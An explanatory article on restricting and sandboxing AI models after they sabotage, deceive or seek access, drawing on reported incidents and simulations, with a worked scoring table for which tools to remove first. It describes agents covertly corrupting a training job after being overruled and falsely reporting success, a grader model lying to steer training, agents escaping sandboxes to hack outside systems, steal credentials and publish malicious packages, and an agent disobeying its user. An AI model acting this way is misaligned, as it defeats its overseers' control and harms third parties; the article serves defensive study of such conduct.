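# Sandboxing an AI model and removing its tools after it shows dangerous behavior

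## What it means to restrict a model for its behavior

Sandboxing an AI model and removing its tools limit what the model can do while keeping it running. A developer may take these steps after seeing the model sabotage work, deceive the people who oversee it or seek access it wasn't given. The developer changes the model's surroundings but not the model itself, for example by cutting its internet connection or refusing to run the code it writes. *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, a UA.News article relaying TechCrunch, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic removed live internet access from all internal evaluations of its AI agents. Some of those agents had exploited flaws in websites, including those of US government agencies, and one had sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic intends to keep the restriction until it is confident that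 it can control and track what such systems do.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro handled the coding and experiments of a fictional research team. The team was using a training method to remove certain concepts from another model. The agent objected twice. The project lead told it that the decision was final and removed its permission to post in the team's decision channel. The agent then reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would just restart it, so it replaced the job's approved input with zeros. The job ran for three hours and left normal-looking logs, but made none of the intended changes. The agent reported success and admitted the swap only when the lead asked whether the run had used the approved files.

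The lead must now decide what this agent can still access. She has already removed its permission to post in a channel, but that made no difference because the damage required only the ability to write a file where the training job would pick it up.

A model is a trained network that takes in text or other data and produces an output. It becomes an agent when a developer runs it in a loop where it chooses an action, sees the result and continues. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. A tool is a function outside the model that it can call, such as a command shell, a browser or a payment service. The model only writes a request for the tool, and ordinary software around the model carries out or refuses the request, so the developer can intervene at that point. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, for instance, describes a classifier that catches attempts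 to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. To remove a tool altogether, the developer has the software refuse every request for it.

A model's affordances are its tools and anything else its surroundings let it do. In the simulated laboratory, the training job loaded a file from a folder without checking that it matched the approved version, which was an affordance even if nobody had thought of it as one. A sandbox is an environment built so that what runs inside it can affect things outside only through approved channels. An escape occurs when a model reaches something its sandbox should have put out of reach.

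### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most of the safety rules that AI companies have written for themselves are based on what a model can do. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes the usual procedure. The developer tests whether a model has abilities that could enable severe harm, such as giving substantial help with chemical or biological weapons. If the model crosses a set threshold, the developer applies protective measures, even if nobody has seen the model attempt anything harmful, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

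A finding about behavior concerns the model's disposition, or what it tends to do when it has the chance. A flagged model is one that its developer treats as dangerous because of its observed behavior, and not only its measured ability. It may be no more capable than a model the company has already released, but the developer is worried because it has already done something dangerous or tried to.

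METR's *Progress Report* (2026), from a nonprofit that tests AI agents, separates an agent's disposition to cause harm from its means of doing so. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, asking what the agents were capable of, whether they would attempt harmful actions and whether such attempts could succeed against the safeguards in place. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. A model with a bad disposition can therefore do limited harm if it lacks the means. Removing a model's tools relies on this, because it takes away the means while leaving the model's ability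 and disposition unchanged.

The behavior that gets a model flagged is usually sabotage, deception or power-seeking, and the quality of the evidence differs for each. The tampering with the training job is a clear example of sabotage. When Lynch and colleagues ran that scenario 20 times with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model interfered with the job in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, though each of them delayed or altered the job without permission at least once and told the team.

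The same researchers tested deception by using models as graders. Each grader read a record in which another model refused an instruction, and had to say whether that model had complied. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that a "no" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the false answer in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that a "yes" would count against the behavior, the figure fell to 16.7%. In some of the written reasoning, the grader acknowledged the refusal but still labeled it as compliance. Such a grader can do harm without a shell or browser because a training process will act on its answer, so removing its tools would not prevent that harm.

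Power-seeking is the hardest of the three to illustrate from real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case involving a long-running model whose access OpenAI had paused and later restored in limited form. During a replay of earlier tasks, the model noticed that a resource was missing, logged in to its user's other machines and tried to enter other employees' machines, with no good reason to do either. OpenAI rated this low in severity. METR knows of no agent outside artificial scenarios that has taken egregious steps to gain long-term power, but it routinely found agents deceiving people or exceeding their authority to finish a hard task, or to appear to have finished it. For now, the real cases are better described as seeking access the model was not given than as seeking power.

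The case for taking bad dispositions seriously rests on real incidents as well as simulations. METR says it put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment, and Lynch and colleagues are cautious about their own results because they went looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found some. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* excludes tests designed to provoke misbehavior and lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. The list depends mostly on what companies chose to publish, so there may be worse cases that nobody caught or reported.

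A disposition is also much harder to establish than an ability. One working exploit shows that a model can write exploits, but one lie shows only that a model will lie at some rate, in some situations, and the grading experiment shows how much a single sentence in the prompt can change that rate. Twenty clean runs therefore prove little. A model may also recognize that it is being tested. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sabotage scenario might be an evaluation, and nobody can say with confidence what it would have done had it been sure that it was or wasn't being tested.

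Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing methods on models deliberately trained to sabotage the company. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of two harmless models. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were, so an audit might still miss a model that does. A clean audit is therefore a much weaker reason to lift restrictions on a model than seeing sabotage is to impose them.

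Whether the model knew what it was doing also matters. An agent that deletes the wrong folder, by mistake or to hide something, should lose permission to delete files, but only an agent that was hiding something is likely to look for another way to get the same result.

### A suspect inside the system

Ordinary agent security is concerned with attackers rather than with the model itself. In a request for public comment on securing AI agents, the US standards agency NIST (2026) distinguished between models that encounter hostile data, models that someone has corrupted during training, and models that take harmful actions without any hostile input. The best-known problem, which NIST calls agent hijacking, involves hostile data. An attacker plants instructions in an email, a file or a website, and the agent follows them because it receives its developer's instructions and the outside material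 as one combined input. In ordinary misuse, the attacker is the user and simply asks for something harmful.

In both situations the developer can rely on the model to cooperate, though it can be fooled. The developer can train it to rank its instructions and distrust text from outside, filter its inputs, or close the accounts of abusive users. These defenses assume that the model would behave well if no one interfered with it. A developer can no longer assume this of a flagged model, which may sabotage a result even when the user is honest and the files contain nothing malicious. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* compares such a model to an insider threat, a trusted coworker who begins to act against the company.

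One of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues shows both a user misusing a model and a model acting against its user's instructions. A fictional founder who is closing his company asks the agent on his laptop to help conceal a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 edited the payment out of a company record at his request. In another, it passed facts from his files to the lawyer and warned the investors after he had told it to stop. Its motive was arguably decent, but it used private information, disobeyed instructions and did something nobody could undo. Defenses against a dishonest founder would not have stopped this, but removing the agent's ability to send messages would have prevented the warnings whatever its motive.

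A flagged model is partly comparable to a suspect employee, but it is harder to restrict. One reason is that it may work tirelessly against the restriction. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox, whereas the long-running model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside it. A safeguard that can stop an accident may not withstand hours of repeated attempts.

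The model may also know about the restriction. The agent in the simulated laboratory learned from the team's message history that it had lost its posting rights, then chose a method that would not draw attention. A developer can avoid telling the model about a restriction, but a refused request is still evidence of it, and an agent that can read internal messages or configuration files may learn much about what its overseers suspect.

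A restriction has to cover every running copy of the model. A developer may be running the same trained network in thousands of sessions, some with access to production code and some with no access to anything, and dangerous behavior in one session is evidence about all of them. If one run in a thousand would find a gap in the restriction, a developer with many thousands of runs should expect some run to find it. A second copy of the flagged model is also not an independent guard over the first, since it presumably shares the disposition that caused the concern.

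METR found today's models markedly weaker at stealth and at anticipating an adversary than at engineering, though it also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Much of ordinary security still applies. NIST notes that organizations already limit agents by least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats the choice of an agent's tools as something that can contain or amplify a weakness. These measures remain useful because they restrict the agent's permissions and do not depend on its good intentions.

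### Tool removal among the other responses

Removing tools is one of several ways to respond to a dangerous model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the responses for a model already in use into restrictions on users, limits on how often anyone can call the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, restrictions on its uses, and shutdown. It counts "tool use limits", such as blocking web browsing or calls to other software, as restrictions on use, and "autonomy limits", which can confine a model to answering questions, as restrictions on capability. All of these responses depend on the developer controlling access, so they are of little help once the model's weights are public. The Frontier Model Forum later grouped its members' practices by how they work: limiting what a model knows, training it to behave, detecting and interrupting bad conduct, controlling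 access, and helping outsiders defend themselves. It places sandboxing and model permissions under access control and considers them especially relevant to misalignment, because they limit the harm a model can do even when other safeguards fail. Retraining is more ambitious because it aims to change the model's disposition, but the Forum regards its reliability as an open question and warns that a model might fake good behavior to avoid further modification. Cutting the number of users reduces misuse but helps much less when a model misbehaves for honest users. Full withdrawal is the surest response and the most expensive, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to use it once many customers' products depend on the model.

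A developer can remove tools quickly and restore them later, without first understanding why the model misbehaved. But the disposition stays in place, so safety depends entirely on the barrier around the model. The developer has to decide what to remove, how to enforce the removal, and how far to trust it. The lead in the simulated laboratory would have to recognize that write access to the job's folder was the permission that mattered, revoke it in a way the agent cannot reverse, and then decide whether to believe the next morning's summary.

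## The first response: stop everything, then grant access back piece by piece

A developer that catches a model misbehaving usually doesn't know how far the behavior went, which other copies share it or what the model can still reach. The safest first response is therefore to stop every run that could affect outside systems, and then decide what access to restore. OpenAI had to do this in July 2026, after agents in a test of hacking ability got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's detailed accounts of the response include steps that it took late or had to repeat.

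### The first steps in order

The developer should suspend runs before doing anything else, because an agent that is still running can undo the other steps. The urgent ones are those that can execute code, reach a network, write to shared storage or send messages. A run where the model works as a grader is also urgent if a training process acts on its answers.

Responders passed up an early chance to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models try to exploit software flaws. Agents were using a package server, an internal store of software shared by many sandboxes, to leave each other messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later, the agents' activity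 brought the server down, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it.

The next task is to find every copy of the model and every derivative (any model the developer trained from it or on its outputs). A derivative may share the disposition under a different name. The alert that set off OpenAI's full response came on July 19. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all computing jobs involving the family of research models that drove the intrusion. On July 25, OpenAI stopped training and running the model itself and its derivatives. On July 29, it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had carried little traffic. The search took ten days, even though OpenAI controlled all the computers involved.

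OpenAI later built a system that should shorten such a search. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central service that tracks every research job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job has an ID, and before producing output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. When a monitoring system asks Control Room to stop a job, the software refuses the job's later requests. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request. OpenAI put the check in this software because research teams write their own job code and change it often. A copy running outside the system would avoid the check. The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает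 ИИ-модель*, says the company therefore also looks continually for models that bypass it.

Revoking the model's credentials includes revoking those it found or created as well as those it was given. On July 19, agents from a different internal OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in the package server's storage. They could use the key to issue themselves new administrator credentials, so canceling any single credential would have achieved little. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages.

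Cleaning up can destroy evidence, so someone should copy logs and files before anyone rebuilds a machine. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were looking at the same intrusion. The logs also have to be stored where the model can't alter them. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to change their outputs or message logs to fool automated graders, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

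The developer should then restrict access to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Otherwise, a researcher who hasn't heard about the incident may restart the model. Deleting the weights would also prevent this, but investigators may need the model to find out why it misbehaved. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys.

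Finally, the developer has to name the people who may authorize a restart. One OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the server's failure in July did not know how significant this was. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Many people should be able to stop a run, since the most a mistaken stop does is lose some time. Fewer should be able to approve a restart, which can repeat the incident if it is a mistake. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's rule for the most severe alerts is that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

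### Removing tools or granting them back

After stopping the runs, the developer can either remove whatever looks dangerous from the existing setup, or cut off all the model's access and add tools back one at a time. The second method also removes any access that nobody thought to list, which the model would keep under the first.

OpenAI tried both approaches within about two weeks. After the package server failed in early July, OpenAI removed the parts it knew to be dangerous. It rebuilt the server, removed a credential that many workloads shared, blocked the routes it knew to be vulnerable and limited the kinds of request agents could make. Evaluations resumed on July 7. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, an agent used another flaw to reach the public internet through the rebuilt server just after midnight UTC on July 8. Later that day, agents had a new message board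 on the server. OpenAI had dealt with the weaknesses it knew about, but the sandboxes could still reach the internet through the server.

On July 20, OpenAI initially denied all outbound access to workloads in its research sandboxes, required each workload to run inside a virtual machine, and blocked the package server before removing it from that environment. The sandboxes could no longer connect to the server, so nobody had to find its remaining flaws first.

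The two methods also fail differently. When a reviewer grants permissions back one at a time and forgets one that a harmless job needs, the job breaks and its owner complains. If the reviewer instead removes only the dangerous permissions and misses one, there is no sign of the mistake until the model uses it. This matters especially with a flagged model, which may be looking for permissions the reviewer missed.

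In the simulated laboratory, the lead removed the agent's permission to post and left everything else in place. If she had first removed all access, the agent would have had no write access until someone requested it. A request to write to the folder that feeds the training job might have led her to ask whether the job checked its input. But she might also have approved the request without asking, since a busy reviewer can approve a dangerous permission as easily as overlook one.

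Access granted back after everything has been removed can still be unsafe. OpenAI deliberately provided the package server so that sandboxes could install software without contacting public package stores directly. But access to the server also gave agents a place to leave messages and a connection to a machine with internet access. A reviewer has to ask whether the job needs a tool, what the tool connects to, what else it can do and who else uses it.

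Revoking all access halts work, most of which may have been harmless. Each job's owner must work out what the job needs, perhaps for the first time, and requests pile up waiting for review. As the queue grows, so does the pressure to approve requests in bulk. Removing only one tool is still reasonable when the finding is narrow and its cause is clear, as with an accidental deletion, but it is a poor choice when nobody knows how the model reached the systems it did.

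When a developer removes a tool, it should also withdraw the tasks that require it. In May 2026 OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files while blocking its access to the internet. The agent tried to break through the package server to get the files. OpenAI says it had not meant to create an impossible task.

### OpenAI's workload-by-workload review

OpenAI's first pause stopped inference by its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could access the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause covered more than the model that had led the attack. OpenAI restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes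 first.

OpenAI placed the strictest limits on the internal research model, stopping its training and inference and quarantining its weights. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the intrusion, stayed available to customers. OpenAI argued that the evaluation had run without the safeguards it uses in its products. It later tested how readily a model attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. That is a fair reason to treat the evaluation and the products differently. But the company ran the test itself and covered only one kind of misconduct, and a model that attacks less often under different instructions may still have the same disposition.

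By August 18, OpenAI had defined stronger requirements for research workloads and begun to put them in place. Code written by a model had to run in a more strongly isolated sandbox, as did software that an attacker could compromise through the model's output, presumably including programs that open files the model has produced. Other controls separated risky workloads from the internet, so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach it. OpenAI was also removing vulnerable shared services, reducing standing privileges (permissions that an account holds even when it doesn't need them), collecting more security logs and automating simulated attacks on the boundaries.

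The strictest requirements applied to all cyber-related workloads and to those involving Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking ability. Many Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August because staff had not finished moving them to the new environments. Cyber evaluations were not cleared automatically even with a lower risk rating, and ExploitGym stayed off.

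OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads first. This makes sense, since a company needs that research to understand what went wrong and to test its repairs. Yet ExploitGym was itself a safety evaluation, run to decide what safeguards a model needed. Knowing that a workload is safety research doesn't tell a company how much access it has, so this work can move first but has to meet the same requirements as other workloads.

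OpenAI says that the engineering work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for successful outcomes, and paused this kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports outside experts' estimates that the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. No total is public, and the lost research time may well have cost more than the computing. Work on customer products continued throughout, which must have made the pause easier to bear.

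The Insider reports that in September, after the review, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models again. Training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

OpenAI now requires approval before research jobs start, as well as before they restart. Raj reports that every research workload that runs a model as an agent must link to an approved safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer can still approve a weak argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it describes matching the rigor of aviation safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds a safety review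 before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers.

### What the safety frameworks commit to

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mostly covers what to do with a capable model rather than a flagged one. Version 3.1, from April 2026, follows the usual industry procedure of setting thresholds, which it calls capability levels. The most relevant level concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can understand its surroundings and get around basic oversight well enough that, without further measures, Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

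After that point, Google may consider the model's behavior, including its propensities, or dispositions, and past incidents, when it assesses the remaining risk. Evidence of misalignment would require stronger safeguards. Google says these "may include" monitoring, auditing, alignment training and "limiting affordances", such as restricting the model's tools, but it does not require tool restriction.

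This leaves two gaps for a flagged model. First, the framework treats a model that has reached none of the levels as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, because it should be unable to contribute much to severe harm. A weak model that sabotages its work would therefore not trigger any response under the framework. Second, when a model does reach the misalignment level, Google tests whether safeguards are adequate for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, but not for further development. OpenAI's research model was never meant for release and did its damage during evaluations, which might well count as development under Google's rules. Google notes that other policies may impose stricter measures, so it could still restrict such a model, but the framework does not require it to.

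OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also focuses on capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same month, welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment during internal use but found the proposed safeguards inadequate. It argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it states no level of assurance. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

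A model's abilities can trigger the framework, as they did with Astra, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that on August 7 the company concluded from evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls, which included restricted network and tool access.

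Anthropic's earlier promise to pause development also depended on discoveries about capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and the company dialed back that language in February 2026. As Axios describes it, even the original promise covered when to stop developing a model, not which tools to remove from one that had misbehaved. But Anthropic was responding to behavior when it cut its agent evaluations off from the internet in October.

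The plan that OpenAI published after the July incident contains the clearest commitments to act in response to a model's behavior. OpenAI is writing rules that would require escalation if a model tries to get around a boundary, coordinates between runs without authorization or bypasses another company's security. The response would depend on severity. OpenAI also plans to decide who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve restoration. The plan does not make tool removal automatic in any of these cases. Whoever has authority over the restart decides which tools the model gets back.

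## Which tools and permissions to remove first

A developer deciding which tools and permissions a flagged model may keep needs some way to rank them by danger. The developer can then remove them one at a time, starting with the most dangerous, or, if it has already stopped everything, restore the least dangerous first.

### Five criteria

Five properties decide where an affordance belongs in the ranking:

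1. Whether it reaches outside the sandbox. The developer can discard a sandbox and start again, but it can't discard a stranger's server.
2. Whether the model can use it to obtain other affordances. A calculator leads nowhere, while a shell can lead to almost anything on the machine.
3. Whether anyone can undo its effects. A backup may restore a deleted file, but nobody can make a recipient forget a message.
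4. Whether the overseers can see its use. A log might show that the model ran a program without showing what the program did.
5. How much the permitted work needs it.

The developer has to consider how dangerous a tool is separately from how much the job needs it. They can immediately remove a tool the job hardly uses, even if it is only slightly dangerous. If the job depends on a dangerous tool, the developer has to replace it with a more limited one or leave the job paused.

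The owner of a job may well say that the job needs every tool and permission it has, so it helps to measure whether removing some would block legitimate work. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) checks for excessive blocking by measuring how often an agent can see the tool it needs next and how many tasks fail because a legitimately needed tool never became available. A developer could calculate both by replaying old, harmless tasks under the proposed restrictions.

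Iyer and Babu also sort tools into three levels of risk. Tools that only read are low risk, tools that make reversible changes are medium risk, and tools whose effects are irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfer something of value are high risk. Two people labeled each tool separately, and the higher label was used when they disagreed. This rule is worth copying because a label that is too high adds one extra approval, while one that is too low can expose a dangerous tool.

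Iyer and Babu's levels need changing for a flagged model, though. They were worried about an agent being fooled by hostile text, so they could treat reading as nearly harmless. But a flagged model may read to find something it can use. During the Hugging Face incident, agents inside OpenAI's own systems were able to read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

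### Why code execution, outbound access and credentials usually rank highest

A shell is dangerous because an agent can use it to write replacements for most other tools. If a developer removes the agent's file-deletion tool but leaves the shell, the agent can still delete files. Even an agent with no bad intent can do a lot of damage with a shell. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites one that had remote shell access to a user's computer and changed the system until the computer was unusable.

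Outbound access lets a model act on systems where the developer has no backups, logs or right to be. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models broke into the real systems of three organizations. The models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

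In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional name. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it recognized that the system was real and continued the attack. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

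The remaining run, by Claude Mythos 5, shows how a model can use outbound access to gain other kinds of access. To publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, the model needed an account, which required an email address. It tried to get a phone number and the money to pay for one, failed, and eventually found a free email provider. The package stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used to get further into the company's infrastructure. Nobody had given the model the email account, the PyPI account or the credentials, and it got all of them through a connection that should have been closed.

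Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told that nothing was real. That is fair for most of what happened, but less so for the runs in which Opus 4.7 knew otherwise. Closing the connection would have prevented all three incidents whatever the models believed, so the explanation hardly matters for ranking tools. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic did not find the incidents until late July, and neither of the two organizations it had managed to contact had noticed anything.

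Web research may not be a milder permission than others, because an agent that is only supposed to read can also act on the servers it reaches. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes a case from June 19, 2026. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the public models was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance program. It found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in.

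The agent's task was to look up information, but a tool that sends requests to a server can also change things on it if the server has a flaw. So a reviewer should score a web tool by the requests it can send rather than by its intended task.

The Medicare case also scored badly on visibility, even though OpenAI had a record of the run. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs, and emailed the responsible agency on September 10. Nobody noticed the message in the agency's public inbox for almost 36 hours. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complaining about the delay and promising to examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. A log that someone reads two months later helps an investigation but doesn't limit the harm, so an affordance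 should score well on visibility only if somebody will see its use in time to act.

Credentials also rank high because a stolen password, unlike a shell, still works after the run has ended and the sandbox is gone. It works on any system that accepts it, including for any other copy of the model that finds it. Using a stolen password also hides the intrusion, because the system logs the access as coming from an authorized user.

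### Permissions that are dangerous together

Some tools and permissions are fairly safe alone but dangerous together. To leak private data, a model needs both access to the data and a way to send it out. The agent on the fictional founder's laptop had both, so it could pass facts from his files to a lawyer.

Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing permissions one by one misses dangerous combinations. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. Or it may be able to write to a place that another agent reads from, and so influence whatever that agent can do. In the simulated laboratory, the flagged agent had ordinary permission to write to a folder, and the training job had ordinary permission to load its input from that folder.

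Parisel also treats any direct channel between two agents as two-way, because an agent that only receives tasks still sends back answers, and an answer can contain instructions. This is deliberately cautious, since one agent may be able to influence another without ever having done so. A company that cut every such path would have few working agents left. For a flagged model, the caution seems right, at least until someone has checked what the agents connected to it can do.

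For each tool or permission, the reviewer lists what the model could read through it, what it could change, and which people or programs rely on those things it could change. The check requires no theory, and eight tools and permissions make 28 pairs, which one person can go through in an afternoon.

### Matching the removal to the behavior

The five criteria apply to any flagged model, but the developer also knows what this one did.

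If the model committed sabotage, the permission to look at is write access to work that others rely on. Write access to training data, shared code or a test suite lets the model do damage that spreads as people use the result, while write access to a scratch folder that nobody reads is almost harmless. This kind of sabotage may never involve the internet, and it can look like ordinary work.

If the model deceived its overseers, they should stop relying on its reports about its own work and remove its ability to edit logs, test results or anything else they would use to check those reports. Five of the incidents METR had collected by June 2026 involved steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. METR judged that routine monitoring could still have caught every incident on its list, but this holds only while the model cannot edit the logs. A deceptive model should also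 lose any role in which its judgments have consequences, such as grading another model's answers for training.

When a model seeks power, its developer has reason to review its access to credentials and computing resources, its ability to start other agents, and its persistence (any means of staying active or getting back in after a run ends). This applies even if the model doesn't want power for its own sake. Mythos 5 tried to get money because it needed a phone number to finish an exercise. But the same access would help a model with larger ambitions, and a developer may not be able to tell from outside which kind of model it has.

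These categories overlap, and a model caught at one kind of misbehavior may also be engaging in another that the developer hasn't caught. The developer can use the finding to decide which access to remove first, but can't infer from it that the remaining access is safe.

### An illustration: a coding agent with eight affordances

Suppose a company uses an agent to fix bugs in its private software. The example and its scores are invented. The agent can read the code repository, write to it, run commands in a shell, install packages, fetch web pages, message colleagues, use a deployment key that releases software to customers, and start sub-agents. A reviewer scores each tool and permission 0, 1 or 4 on the four criteria of danger. The scale comes from Iyer and Babu, who gave high-risk tools a 4 so that one of them would outweigh two medium ones. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, two medium scores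 would equal a high one.

When two totals are equal, the tool or permission that the job needs less goes first. The order then changes with the behavior found. After sabotage, the key, the shell and write access move to the front because they can alter work other people use. After power-seeking, the key, web fetch, sub-agents and the shell move to the front because they can provide credentials, computing, persistence or more agents.

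| Affordance | Reaches outside | Leads to more access | Hard to undo | Hard to see | Total | Need | Order after sabotage | Order after power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment key | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 13 | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Web fetch | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 13 | Medium | 4 | 2 |
| Starting sub-agents | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 | Low | 5 | 3 |
| Shell | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 | High | 2 | 4 |
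| Messaging | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 9 | Low | 6 | 5 |
| Package installation | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Medium | 7 | 6 |
| Write repository | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | High | 3 | 7 |
| Read repository | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | High | 8 | 8 |

The shell gets only a 1 for outside reach because the example assumes a closed network. If the network were open, the shell would also total 13, and removing web fetch while leaving the shell would accomplish nothing. Messaging gets a 0 for being hard to see because the recipients see every message. Package installation counts as reaching outside because the packages come from a server that other systems also use.

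After a power-seeking finding, the reviewer first removes the agent's deployment key, and a person releases the software instead. The reviewer removes web fetch next, and the company can replace the lost online documentation with a saved copy. Removing sub-agents then slows the work. Removing the shell disrupts it more, because the agent can no longer run its own tests and a separate system has to run them. The reviewer then removes messaging, since the agent might persuade a colleague to give it access, and finally package installation, which the agent can by then lose with little further disruption.

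After the agent loses its shell, it can still read and write code. The company can probably let it keep doing so if someone first searches the repository for passwords left there by mistake. The agent should write only to a separate copy of the code, and no automated system should run that copy until a person has reviewed the changes. Otherwise a build server may run the agent's code with the server's own credentials, which would let the agent execute commands again.

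A sabotage finding moves write access more than any other item, from seventh to third, behind the key and the shell. Write access has one of the lowest totals in the table because each change is recorded, reversible and confined to the repository, but it is all a saboteur needs to plant a flaw in the company's product. Once write access is removed, the agent can still read code and propose changes as text, and a person decides whether to apply them. This is slow, and the person may still approve a subtle flaw.

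The company should remove web fetch because the agent can still read private code and could use web fetch to send that code out. The sabotage finding gives no direct reason for this, but the check for pairs of permissions that are dangerous together does. Removing read access instead would stop the agent from fixing bugs. The company must also remove sub-agents unless it is certain that they can't hold permissions their parent has lost. Messaging could stay if it reaches only the reviewer. The company should also remove package installation, since it is useless to an agent that can't run anything.

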